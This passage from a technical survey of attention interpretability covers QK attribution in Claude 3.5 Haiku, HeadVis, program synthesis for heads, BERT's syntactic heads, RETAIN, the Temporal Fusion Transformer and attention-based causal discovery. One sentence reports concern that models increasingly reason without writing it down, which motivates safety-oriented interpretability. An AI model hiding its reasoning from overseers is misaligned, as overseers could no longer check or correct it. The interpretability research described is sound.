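The term in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's position. A head that attends strongly but writes something unrelated to the target feature gets a loading near zero.

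The formula covers only one attention layer at a time. Chains of heads can connect features several layers apart, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a dictionary of features for the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But these edges also pass through feed-forward networks, so they lack the exact linearity of the earlier graphs.

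On the Aunt Sally text, the method revealed a less literal form of induction than the one in small models. The heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and, in particular, to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where the selected heads computed their attention scores, leaving the values those heads copied unchanged. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads, partly because of self-repair. When they froze attention in the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

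An edge can also have several independent causes, each a different pair of matching features. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", the feature for "Mary" at the reading position matched a feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The "Mary" feature hardly interacted with the aunt-or-uncle features.

### How a model picks the right answer

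For the World War II question, head loadings pointed to a fairly small set of heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the main interaction as a match between a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key feature for a correct answer. The query-side bias also matched the "correct answer" feature. Because the bias is the same for every text, these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without a multiple-choice question, and such a question strengthens the tendency.

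Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the "correct answer" features on the key side. They first weakened these features on the tokens for answer B, and in two further tests they also added them to the tokens for A or C. If the mechanism is right, the model's answer should move away from B and towards whichever option gained the features. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism.

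This explains the edge in terms of "correct answer" features, but not how the model recognised the correct answer. The graph traces these features partly to others that represent 1945 as the end of the war and to features on the question, but the rest can't be traced because of error terms.

Sometimes the reason for an edge matters more than the token at its other end. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red, the colour token attended to "banana" in both cases, but through different heads. Heads that attended when the colour fitted the fruit wrote a feature for plausible properties, while those that attended when it did not wrote one for discordant statements. In the "yellow" prompt, replacing yellow with red in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". A heatmap averaged over heads could show much the same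 edge from "banana" in both prompts and hide the difference that determined the answer.

The same heads behaved similarly on "18+5=23" and "18+6=23". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence in either the fruit or the arithmetic prompts that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the stated one. The heads appeared to check directly whether two properties matched.

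### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a score, but softmax turns scores into weights by comparing them. Suppose that in the three-position example, one pair of features subtracts 2 from the score of position 2. The second row shows what would happen without that pair:

| | Scores against positions 1, 2 and 3 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| With the negative pair | 1.95, 0.69, 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
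| Without it | 1.95, 2.69, 0 | 0.31, 0.65, 0.04 |

More than half of the weight on position 1 depends on a pair of features at position 2, and that pair does not appear in the attribution for position 1. Conversely, a pair that adds 0.6 to all three scores would appear in every attribution without changing any of the weights.

Kamath and colleagues can compute negative terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Steering tests partly fill this gap because they let the whole softmax respond, but someone must first guess which features to change.

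### What heads do on ordinary text

In the examples so far, researchers started from a task and looked for the heads that perform it. Luger and colleagues instead started from single heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and used HeadVis, an interactive tool, to examine when each one attended across a wide range of text. One induction head matched more than identical words. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because its QK circuit matched the vowel sound at the ends of the two lines. Its OV circuit then copied the line break.

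Another head had three unrelated functions. Earlier work had described it as measuring line width, because it attends from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also links pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". Its queries, keys and outputs formed three separate clusters, one for each function.

Attribution only partly revealed how the head handles years. It paired a feature for "1" with features for the last three digits, which suggests that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. An attribution can therefore be correct for every example a researcher inspects and still not predict what the head does with a new one.

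The head that chose answers in multiple-choice questions was harder to classify. On ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, including in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. The features differed from case to case, but the head's key matrix mapped several of them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general job, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test it on all their examples.

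Luger and colleagues only partly understood another head, which linked places and people. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. To test whether the head attends to the item that does not belong, they generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as "all cities in" a country, though one was in a different country. In 98% of these sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

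After subtracting averages, Luger and colleagues measured the cosine (from −1 to 1) between the head's query for each country and its keys for cities. It averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head apparently attends to the foreign city not because that city is a good match, but because it suppresses the country's own cities. An attribution for that edge alone would probably miss the main cause, which is those cities' low scores.

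On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, this head attended with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". Luger and colleagues traced the Zambian feature to an earlier head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The earlier head's OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads, so the edge between "Ivory" and "a" depends on content that the earlier head added at "a".

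When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so a typical country other than Zambia also produced most of the fall. These results support the idea that the head suppresses matching places, but they also suggest that something particular to Ivory Coast made the original weight so large. The replacements changed only the reading position, so the evidence for the earlier head's role comes from the attribution and from that head's OV circuit.

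### Four obstacles to a full account

For feed-forward networks, researchers can often replace neurons that have several meanings with features that have one. Luger and colleagues want to do the same for attention, using a set of units that each have a single function and together reproduce what an attention layer does. They identify four obstacles.

One difficulty is that researchers have few well-understood examples and do not yet know what such units generally look like. Few studies have examined heads that attend over long distances, and nobody knows how often heads use competition to follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B".

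Another obstacle is that some heads have several functions. A head can keep these separate by itself because it can write in many directions, whereas a neuron writes in only one, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. Luger and colleagues propose splitting the line-width head into three heads and checking that together they reproduce the original, but nobody has done this yet.

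In attention superposition, one job is spread over several heads, none of which can be understood alone. Luger and colleagues suspect this occurs, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. It can occur in small artificial models, though it is unclear whether heads in real models work the same way.

Even the right unit may be too complex to describe. A feature in a feed-forward network writes along one direction, whereas a head matches queries and keys along as many directions as its query vector has entries, often 64 or 128. Researchers have some experience with objects that have two to six directions, which may be all that most attention units need, but the answer-selection head may need many more.

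### Other ways to break attention into parts

Several methods learn a dictionary for attention layers, much as transcoders do for feed-forward networks. Luger and colleagues compare three whose features each write in a single direction:

| Method | Where the attention pattern comes from |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs | The original model; the features describe the result afterwards |
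| Multi-token transcoders | Frozen patterns of the original heads, mixed together |
| Low-rank sparse attention | New QK circuits, which groups of features share |

In principle, these methods could separate the jobs of one head and combine the parts of a job spread over several heads. But an induction head needs many output directions to copy any of thousands of tokens, so these methods split it into many features even if it has only one job. The features' QK circuits remain as complex as before, so the methods still don't explain why an edge forms.

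Ameisen and colleagues suggested replacing whole attention layers in this way, which would extend their replacement model beyond the feed-forward networks. Kamath and colleagues later tried both multi-token transcoders and dictionaries for attention outputs, but chose residual-stream features instead because the errors from those two methods accumulated across layers until error terms dominated the graphs.

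Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, worked without a dictionary. They chose a property in advance, such as whether an item belongs to the category that a prompt asks about. They then compared keys that had the property, $k^+$, with keys that lacked it, $k^-$:

$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

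$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many prompts. If the keys are the same on average in every other respect, the other contributions cancel, and $\Delta C$ contains only the match due to the property. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the directions in the queries and keys that produce this match.

In Llama 3.1-8B, each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the keys of two items along these five directions moved attention from one item to the other, though not all of it. Lee and colleagues also used prompts that list which box each object is in, followed by a question about one object's box. Some heads attended to the right box based on the object's place in the list, which took two or three directions, and its identity, which took nine or ten. Swapping the keys along both sets of directions moved most of the attention.

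They could also calculate how much of a score these directions left unexplained, and in their published example, part of the score was unexplained. The method finds only properties that someone has thought to test. In experiments with small artificial heads, it recovered the right number of directions when the head had enough dimensions for all the properties, but not when the head had to compress them into fewer.

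### Replacing a head with a program

Luger and colleagues noted that a precise description of the answer-selection head would let them check it against every example. A short computer program can be such a description. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention weights from the text alone. The language model wrote each program from a summary of the head's strongest weights on simple children's stories, then revised it once based on where it predicted well and badly. Generating programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

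They scored each predicted matrix $\hat A$ by its overlap with the real one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. It counts weight on a sink as much as weight on content, so in the three-position example, a program that always attends to the first position scores $2.3/3.7$, or 0.62. But replacing the real weights with the program's would reduce the head's output at position 3 from 0.57 to 0.10, because most of the content comes from position 2.

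For each head, Hayes and colleagues then picked the best program from the whole library, usually one written for a different head. Average overlap was 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for a Llama model with three billion parameters. An appendix gives lower figures for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 0.61 and 0.67. Programs fitted BERT worse, perhaps because its tokens can attend in both directions. Many of the best programs for GPT-2 attended mainly to the first token.

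To test whether the programs could also replace the heads' attention patterns, Hayes and colleagues inserted the programs' predicted weights into the running models, starting with the heads the programs matched best. They left the values and the OV circuits unchanged, so the programs determined only where each head read. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity on the stories was as low as 16%. Accuracy on six question-answering tests did not fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads.

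The comparison with deleted heads makes the second result less impressive. On the question-answering tests, deleting the same heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Up to that point, good accuracy doesn't show that the programs explain the heads, because the models can do without those heads on these tests. On perplexity, a more sensitive measure, programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama, but only beyond about a quarter of the heads in TinyLlama.

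Programs from the wrong category did far more harm than deletion, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads changed. This is probably because many of these heads normally attend mainly to a sink token and add little, while a wrong program makes them copy unexpected content. Where a head attends can therefore matter even when deleting the head has little effect.

### A change of priorities

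No existing method explains all the edges of a large language model, and two of the main groups working on the problem have moved away from that goal. At Anthropic, where Kamath, Luger and their colleagues did their work, the interpretability team's long-term aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that over the previous year the team shifted towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models and is concerned that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

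## Reading edges as syntax, time lags or causes in the data

The methods in the previous section explain what inside a model produced an edge. People also read edges as facts about the data, for example that one word is the object of another, that a sensor reading matters three hours later, or that a drug lowered a patient's blood pressure. To test such an interpretation, researchers need an independent record of the relation. They also need to check that the edges match it better than a simple rule does, because a rule that uses only position is often right. Grammar is the easiest place to start, since linguists have annotated large collections of sentences by hand.

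### Grammar in BERT's heads

In dependency grammar, every word in a sentence except one attaches to a parent word. In "the cat chased a mouse", "mouse" attaches to "chased" as its direct object. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether the 144 attention heads of BERT's base model follow such links. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, ignoring BERT's special tokens. They compared each head's predictions with those of a fixed-offset rule, such as always picking the word two places to the left.

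Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the larger BERT model, which has 384 heads, with different annotated sentences. The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each relation, in percent:

| Relation | Clark and colleagues: best head | Fixed offset | Htut and colleagues: best head | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
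| Determiner ("the" and its noun) | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

For direct objects, the best head was right more than twice as often as the fixed offset. The best head in a BERT with random parameters reached only 12.9%, so picking the best of hundreds of heads does not explain the difference. The gain was small for adjectives, because an adjective usually comes just before its noun. For pairs of nouns such as "stock market", Clark and colleagues' best head scored 70.4% and the fixed offset 70.2%, so a high score may not require any knowledge of grammar. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, counted a head as syntactic only if its accuracy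 was at least 10% higher than that of always choosing the relation's most common relative position.

These scores also measure only the share of word pairs with the relation that the head finds. An accuracy of 86.8% therefore doesn't mean that 86.8% of the head's strong edges join a verb and its object. Clark and colleagues found that in this head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator token, which makes the false edges easy to spot. Other heads may have several unrelated functions, like the head for line breaks and years in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

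No single head captured grammar as a whole. The best one identified the grammatical parent of 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Htut and colleagues built complete trees from each head's weights by finding the tree with the largest total weight. Even though they used the correct root of each sentence, the trees were not much better than chains that link each word to its neighbour.

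Clark and colleagues got further by training a small classifier to combine the heads, weighting each one according to the two words involved. It found 77% of parents. The grammatical information is therefore present across the heads, but the classifier needed annotated sentences to learn how to extract it, and a person looking at one heatmap doesn't have that help.

### Whether models use the grammatical edges

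*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) says research has "amply shown" that heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. The scores above support this for some relations, but they do not show that the model relies on those edges to get the grammar right.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested this by interfering with BERT's training. In ordinary training, the match between attention and grammar rose abruptly, and the model's grammatical ability rose soon afterwards. They measured that ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They then added a term to the training objective:

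$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}$$

The sum runs over grammatically linked pairs of words, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages attention along these links and a negative one encourages it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 training steps:

| Attention along grammatical links | Prediction loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
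|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Discouraging these edges hurt the model's grammar, but encouraging them did not improve it and made the model much worse at predicting words. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for learning grammar. However, a verb and its object are linked in meaning as well as in grammar, so penalising direct attention between them removes both kinds of information. Across ordinary runs with different random starting values, the match between attention and grammar did not correlate with grammatical ability, so a close match is a poor guide to how well a particular model handles grammar.

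Tests on hidden vectors give similar results. Researchers often train a linear map, called a probe, to recover a sentence's dependency tree from the vectors at its words. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, did this for 32 models and found that the quality of the recovered trees did not predict BLiMP accuracy. They also checked constructions where one link decides the answer, such as the link between subject and verb. The probe's success at finding that link agreed with the model's success on the sentence pair only 40–60% of the time.

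Probes succeed more on some relations than others, partly for reasons that have little to do with grammar. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) predicted most of the variation in probe success across five models from the usual distance between the two words and the variety of parent words. They suspect that attention heads have trouble when the same relation requires pointing at very different words. They tested vectors rather than heads, but the idea fits Htut and colleagues' result for adverbial clauses, where the verbs are distant and varied and BERT's best head found them only 26.6% of the time.

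The best evidence that a model moves grammatical information along an edge comes from interventions. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The key to the cabinet". They measured the preference for the correct verb as a difference in log probability, $G$, and replaced a head's output with its average over many sentences:

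$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{averaged}}}{G}$$

Averaging out a single head in layer 13 lowered $G$ from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Inserting the head's output from the sentence with "keys" instead lowered $G$ to −1.25, 68% of the way to −3.48, which would be a full switch to the plural. One direction in the head's output carried almost all of this effect. Further tests traced the information from neurons at the subject, through this head, to neurons that favour one verb form. The path also worked in sentences from Wikipedia.

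This is a real grammatical link, but the head responsible for it can change, so a label such as "the agreement head" holds for one model at one point in its training. After 2,000 training steps, the model chose correctly in 99.0% of sentence pairs, using two heads in layer 15. It later relied on the head in layer 13 instead, while accuracy stayed high. Yao and colleagues saw similar changes in ten runs of a smaller model.

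Attention edges also leave out much of a model's computation. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off components while models transformed the syntax of sentences, and attributed 65% of the total effect to feed-forward networks and 35% to attention. It is also unclear whether heads that follow grammatical dependencies make a model's predictions more humanlike. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) removed heads one at a time and measured how well the model's predictions matched human reading times. The effect of removing dependency-following heads varied between models and reading-time datasets.

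### Hospital visits in RETAIN

Time series and event records rarely come with anything like an annotated parse, so some designers have tried to build models whose weights have a clear meaning from the start. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) did this in *RETAIN* for hospital records, which listed the diagnoses, medications and procedures of about 264,000 patients. To predict heart failure, they trained the model on a case-control data set, which compares patients who developed the disease with patients who did not.

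In the recurrent classifiers of earlier sections, a recurrent network mixes the inputs and attention then weights the mixed states. RETAIN reverses the arrangement. Each visit keeps a simple vector, $v_j = W_{\text{emb}}\,x_j$, where $x_j$ marks which codes the visit contains, and recurrent networks compute only the weights. One network gives each visit a weight $\alpha_j$, and these weights sum to one. The other gives it a vector $\beta_j$ with entries between −1 and 1, which can shrink or reverse each entry of $v_j$. The model adds up the results:

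$$c=\sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j\odot v_j)$$

A final matrix $W$ turns $c$ into a score for heart failure. Every step from $v_j$ to the score is linear once the weights are known, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per code $k$ in each visit $j$, plus a constant:

$$\omega_{jk}=\alpha_j\,W\big(\beta_j\odot W_{\text{emb}}[:,k]\big)\,x_{jk}$$

Suppose each vector has a single entry and $W$ is 1. An early visit has $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.1$ and a code with value 0.5. A later visit has $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.9$ and a code with value 2. The first code contributes $0.8\times0.1\times0.5=0.04$ and the second contributes $0.2\times0.9\times2=0.36$. The later visit's $\alpha$ is a quarter of the early visit's, but its code contributes nine times as much. If the later visit also contained a code with value −1, that code would contribute −0.18.

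RETAIN's formula thus includes the size and sign that a plain heatmap lacks, and its nodes are real visits rather than mixed states. But Choi and colleagues hold $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed when they calculate contributions. The recurrent networks process visits from latest to earliest, so a diagnosis at the latest visit can change the weights of every earlier visit. The formula does not count this effect as part of the diagnosis's contribution. It correctly divides up the score the model computed, but a doctor cannot use it to work out what the score would be if the diagnosis were missing.

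RETAIN's main version uses the order of visits but not their dates, so an edge that spans three visits could cover a week or several years. Choi and colleagues also chose to process visits in reverse order so that recent visits would be likely to get more attention. A heatmap in which recent visits stand out may partly reflect that choice.

### Time steps in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) presents a widely known forecasting model that tries to make several heads readable as one graph. In an ordinary transformer, averaged weights are hard to interpret because each head transforms the values in its own way. The Temporal Fusion Transformer gives all $H$ heads of its attention layer the same value matrix $W_V$. Averaging the heads' outputs is then the same as averaging their weights:

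$$\frac1H\sum_h A^h\,(V W_V)=\Big(\frac1H\sum_h A^h\Big)V W_V$$

For example, if the shared values at two time steps are 2 and 4, a head with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 outputs 2.2, and a head with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 outputs 3.8. The average of these outputs is 3.0, the same result that the averaged weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce. The model also has only one attention layer, so rollout and similar methods are unnecessary.

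This solves the problem of merging heads, but the nodes are still not raw time steps. Before attention, the model selects among the variables at each step, passes the result through an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and adds the LSTM's output to the step's own features. Attention operates on this combined vector, so an edge from Tuesday at noon can carry information from Tuesday morning or from Monday. Deep transformers mix information in a similar way, but here a single recurrent network does most of the mixing before attention.

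Gates complicate the picture further. After attention, the model computes

$$\delta_i=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(\theta_i+\mathrm{gate}(b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the vector that entered the attention layer at step $i$ and $b_i$ is the layer's output. If the gate is nearly closed, the forecast depends on $\theta_i$ and hardly at all on what attention collected. As in the gated language models described earlier, the weights do not show this. A later connection can also bypass the whole block.

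Reviews have nonetheless tended to call such models interpretable because of their design. Shickel and Rashidi called attention perhaps the most widespread form of interpretability for sequences. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, list attention-based models as an example of inherently interpretable models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) credits the Temporal Fusion Transformer with significantly better interpretability than a standard transformer, citing its gates, encoders and weights. Even if a design makes the weights easier to read, they may not identify the right time step.

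### Why a neighbouring step can stand in for the true one

Even if attention read raw measurements, it could pick the wrong time step and still forecast well. Consecutive readings of temperature, blood pressure or electricity use are usually similar, a property called autocorrelation. Suppose an hourly series follows

$$x_t=0.95\,x_{t-1}+\text{noise}$$

so that neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.95, and suppose the quantity to forecast depends only on the reading from five hours earlier. The table shows how much of the variance in that reading a model can recover from different attention weights:

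| Weight on 4 hours before | Weight on 5 hours before | Weight on 6 hours before | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 95% |

The last row gives no weight to the only step that matters, yet it loses only 5% of the information. In noisy data, a difference that small may have little effect on training. If the correlation between neighbours were 0.5, the two wrong choices would recover only 25% and 40% of the information, so training would favour the true step much more strongly.

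Repeating cycles cause the same problem over longer distances. In one test, the Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast a day of hourly electricity use from the previous week's data. If demand follows a daily cycle, demand at noon yesterday and at noon the day before may both predict demand at noon tomorrow. A peak in attention 24 hours back would show that the model used one helpful input, not that electricity use responds to events exactly a day earlier.

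With a recurrent encoder, attention edges can also point to the wrong time lag. If the LSTM state from four hours before has stored the reading from five hours before, a model can attend to the four-hour state and recover the earlier reading in full. Deleting that reading would then damage the forecast, even though deleting the attention edge from the five-hour step might have no effect.

### Comparing edges with a known answer

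Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by generating data themselves. In a planted-lag test, they create a series whose value depends on an input a known number of steps earlier, train a model on it and check whether the largest weight falls on that step. If the inputs are independent random numbers, neighbouring steps contain no information about the true one, so a model that reads the inputs directly has to use the planted lag to forecast well. Success on such inputs does not show that the weights will identify the right lag in smooth, real data. Repeating the test with increasing autocorrelation would show at what level the largest weight moves away from the planted lag.

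In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark of synthetic series with planted informative values, so they knew which variables mattered and when. They tested saliency methods such as gradients on recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and found that the methods generally failed to identify the right variables at the right times. Scoring time steps first and variables second improved the results substantially. These results show that switching from attention to gradients does not guarantee a correct answer in time series. They do not measure how well attention weights find a lag.

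Real data sometimes also contain an independent record against which learned edges can be checked. In *Learning Temporal Attention in Dynamic Graphs with Bilinear Interactions*, Knyazev, Augusta and Taylor (2019) trained a model on calls, text messages and physical proximity to predict who would contact whom next among 83 people. They then compared the attention edges the model learned between people with several kinds of tie recorded in the data. These edges join people rather than time steps, but the comparison still tests whether weights learned for prediction match a relation in the world.

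The comparison used AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the tie gets a larger weight than a randomly chosen pair without it. An AUC of 50% is chance. The table shows the results for the version of the model that favours few edges:

| Recorded tie | Match with ties at the start of the data | Match with ties at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 69% | 84% |
| Socialise twice a week | 66% | 70% |
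| Share blogs or Twitter | 57% | 69% |
| Discuss politics | 63% | 68% |
| Tagged in Facebook photos | 57% | 62% |

Close friendship matched the edges best, which is encouraging for a model trained mainly to predict contacts. But Knyazev and colleagues compared the edges with chance rather than with a simple count of each pair's past contacts, which might also have picked out many friends. They also report training the model on records of new ties as well as contacts, so the edges may not be fully independent of the friendships they were compared with.

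In their second data set, the learned edges matched a real relation but barely improved predictions. Among 284 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the edges matched who followed whom with an AUC of 86%. To measure predictions, Knyazev and colleagues ranked all possible partners for each contact and averaged the rank of the right one. The average was 67.3 with learned edges and 71.6 with fixed random edges, a gap not much larger than the usual variation between runs. Predicting the person a user had contacted most often did better, at 58. Among the 83 people of the first data set, learned edges did help, lowering the average rank from 17.1 to 12.7.

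In some models, the design partly determines what the edges show. *Time-Aware and Transition-Semantic Graph Neural Networks for Interpretable Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (Wang and Damiani, 2025) predicts the next event in business records, such as the handling of a customer's request. Its graph links each event to the one that followed it. One version also applies an exponential decay, so that attention favours events close to the moment of prediction. The paper then uses heatmaps and rankings of events to explain what the model relied on.

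Suppose three events, at distances of 0, 0.5 and 1 from the moment of prediction, would get equal weights without the decay. Multiplying each weight by $e^{-3d}$, where $d$ is the distance, and rescaling gives 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The latest event would look most important in the heatmap, although the model had learned no preference. A fair baseline for a model with built-in decay is the heatmap that the decay alone produces, just as a fixed offset is the baseline for grammar.

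### From prediction to cause

A causal claim means that changing one event would change another, not only that the first precedes and predicts the second. Suppose doctors prescribe tablets for swollen ankles, which can be an early sign of heart failure. A model of hospital records could rightly learn to use the prescription to predict heart failure. RETAIN's formula might give the prescription code a large contribution, and cutting its edge might make the predictions worse. But withholding the tablets would not prevent the disease, because the prescription and the later diagnosis share a cause.

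The same problem limits Granger causality, a standard test in time-series analysis. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if the past values of X and Y together forecast Y better than the past values of Y alone. The result has a causal meaning only if the data include every important common cause and the measurements are frequent enough to show which change came first. Attention-based methods require these conditions and some additional ones.

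Nauta, Bucur and Seifert (2019) proposed one such method, TCDF, in *Causal Discovery with Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*. They train a separate network to predict each series from all the others. Each input series has one learned attention score, which stays the same at every time step, so each edge connects two whole series. Series with high scores become candidate causes. TCDF shuffles each candidate's values in time and keeps the candidate only if the predictions get clearly worse. It uses the network's convolution weights to find the delay between cause and effect.

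The shuffling step tests whether the network uses the series, which a high score alone does not establish. But it still only tests prediction. If a hidden factor affects one series after an hour and another after two, the first will help predict the second, and shuffling the first will make those predictions worse, even though neither series affects the other.

*CausalFormer* (2024) moves further from raw weights by training a transformer to forecast several series, then passing relevance scores back through the whole network to find candidate causes. This addresses the objection that attention weights describe only one step of the computation. The scores still describe what a forecasting model used, so inferring causes from them again requires data on the common causes.

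Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, start from a mathematical analogy. In a linear causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an independent disturbance $u$:

$$x=Gx+u \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=(I-G)^{-1}u$$

Self-attention also produces each output as a weighted sum, and they treat the attention matrix as the counterpart of $(I-G)^{-1}$. If this is right, a single attention weight does not measure only a direct effect. Suppose variable 1 affects variable 2 with strength 0.5, and variable 2 affects variable 3 with strength 0.5. The matrix $G$ has no link from 1 to 3, but $(I-G)^{-1}$ has an entry of 0.25 there, because it includes the indirect effect through variable 2.

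Rohekar and colleagues therefore use the deepest attention layer to estimate which tokens remain correlated once the others are accounted for, rather than drawing the weights themselves as a causal graph. In the chain above, variables 1 and 3 are no longer correlated after accounting for variable 2, so the method would remove the link between them. An established causal discovery algorithm then builds a graph from these results. It can allow for hidden common causes, which TCDF's shuffling test cannot rule out.

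The method requires stronger assumptions about the model. Its last attention layer has to behave like a linear causal system, and independence between variables has to reflect missing causal links rather than effects that happen to cancel. Each token's vector must also still represent that token in the last layer, even though it now contains information from many others. Rohekar and colleagues applied the method to film-review sentiment and to recommendations based on a user's history. There, the graph can suggest which earlier items led the model to its output, but checking whether one purchase caused another would require changing what people buy or see and recording what they do next.

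## Training models so that their edges can be read

Most of the methods so far try to better describe the edges of a trained model. Another approach is to change the model so that its edges mean what people take them to mean. RETAIN was an early attempt to do this for hospital records. Later work has changed how a model turns scores into weights, what the weighted vectors contain and how many edges the model uses.

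### Weights that can be exactly zero

With softmax, a picture with few arrows requires a cut-off chosen afterwards. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, builds the cut-off into the model. It subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$A_{ij}=\max(0,\ s_{ij}-\tau_i)$$

The threshold $\tau_i$ is the number that makes position $i$'s weights add up to one. Entmax is a family of functions that includes both softmax and sparsemax, with a setting that controls how readily weights become zero. Sparsegen offers similar control by dividing the scores by $1-\lambda$ before applying sparsemax, so a larger $\lambda$ (always below 1) tends to give more zeros. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0, the weights are:

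| Function | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

An edge with a small softmax weight can still add a lot to the head's output if its value vector is long, but an edge with zero weight adds nothing. However, the scores alone determine which edges get zero weight. With the scores of the three-position example (1.95, 0.69 and 0), sparsemax would put all the weight on position 1, even though position 2 supplied 70% of the content.

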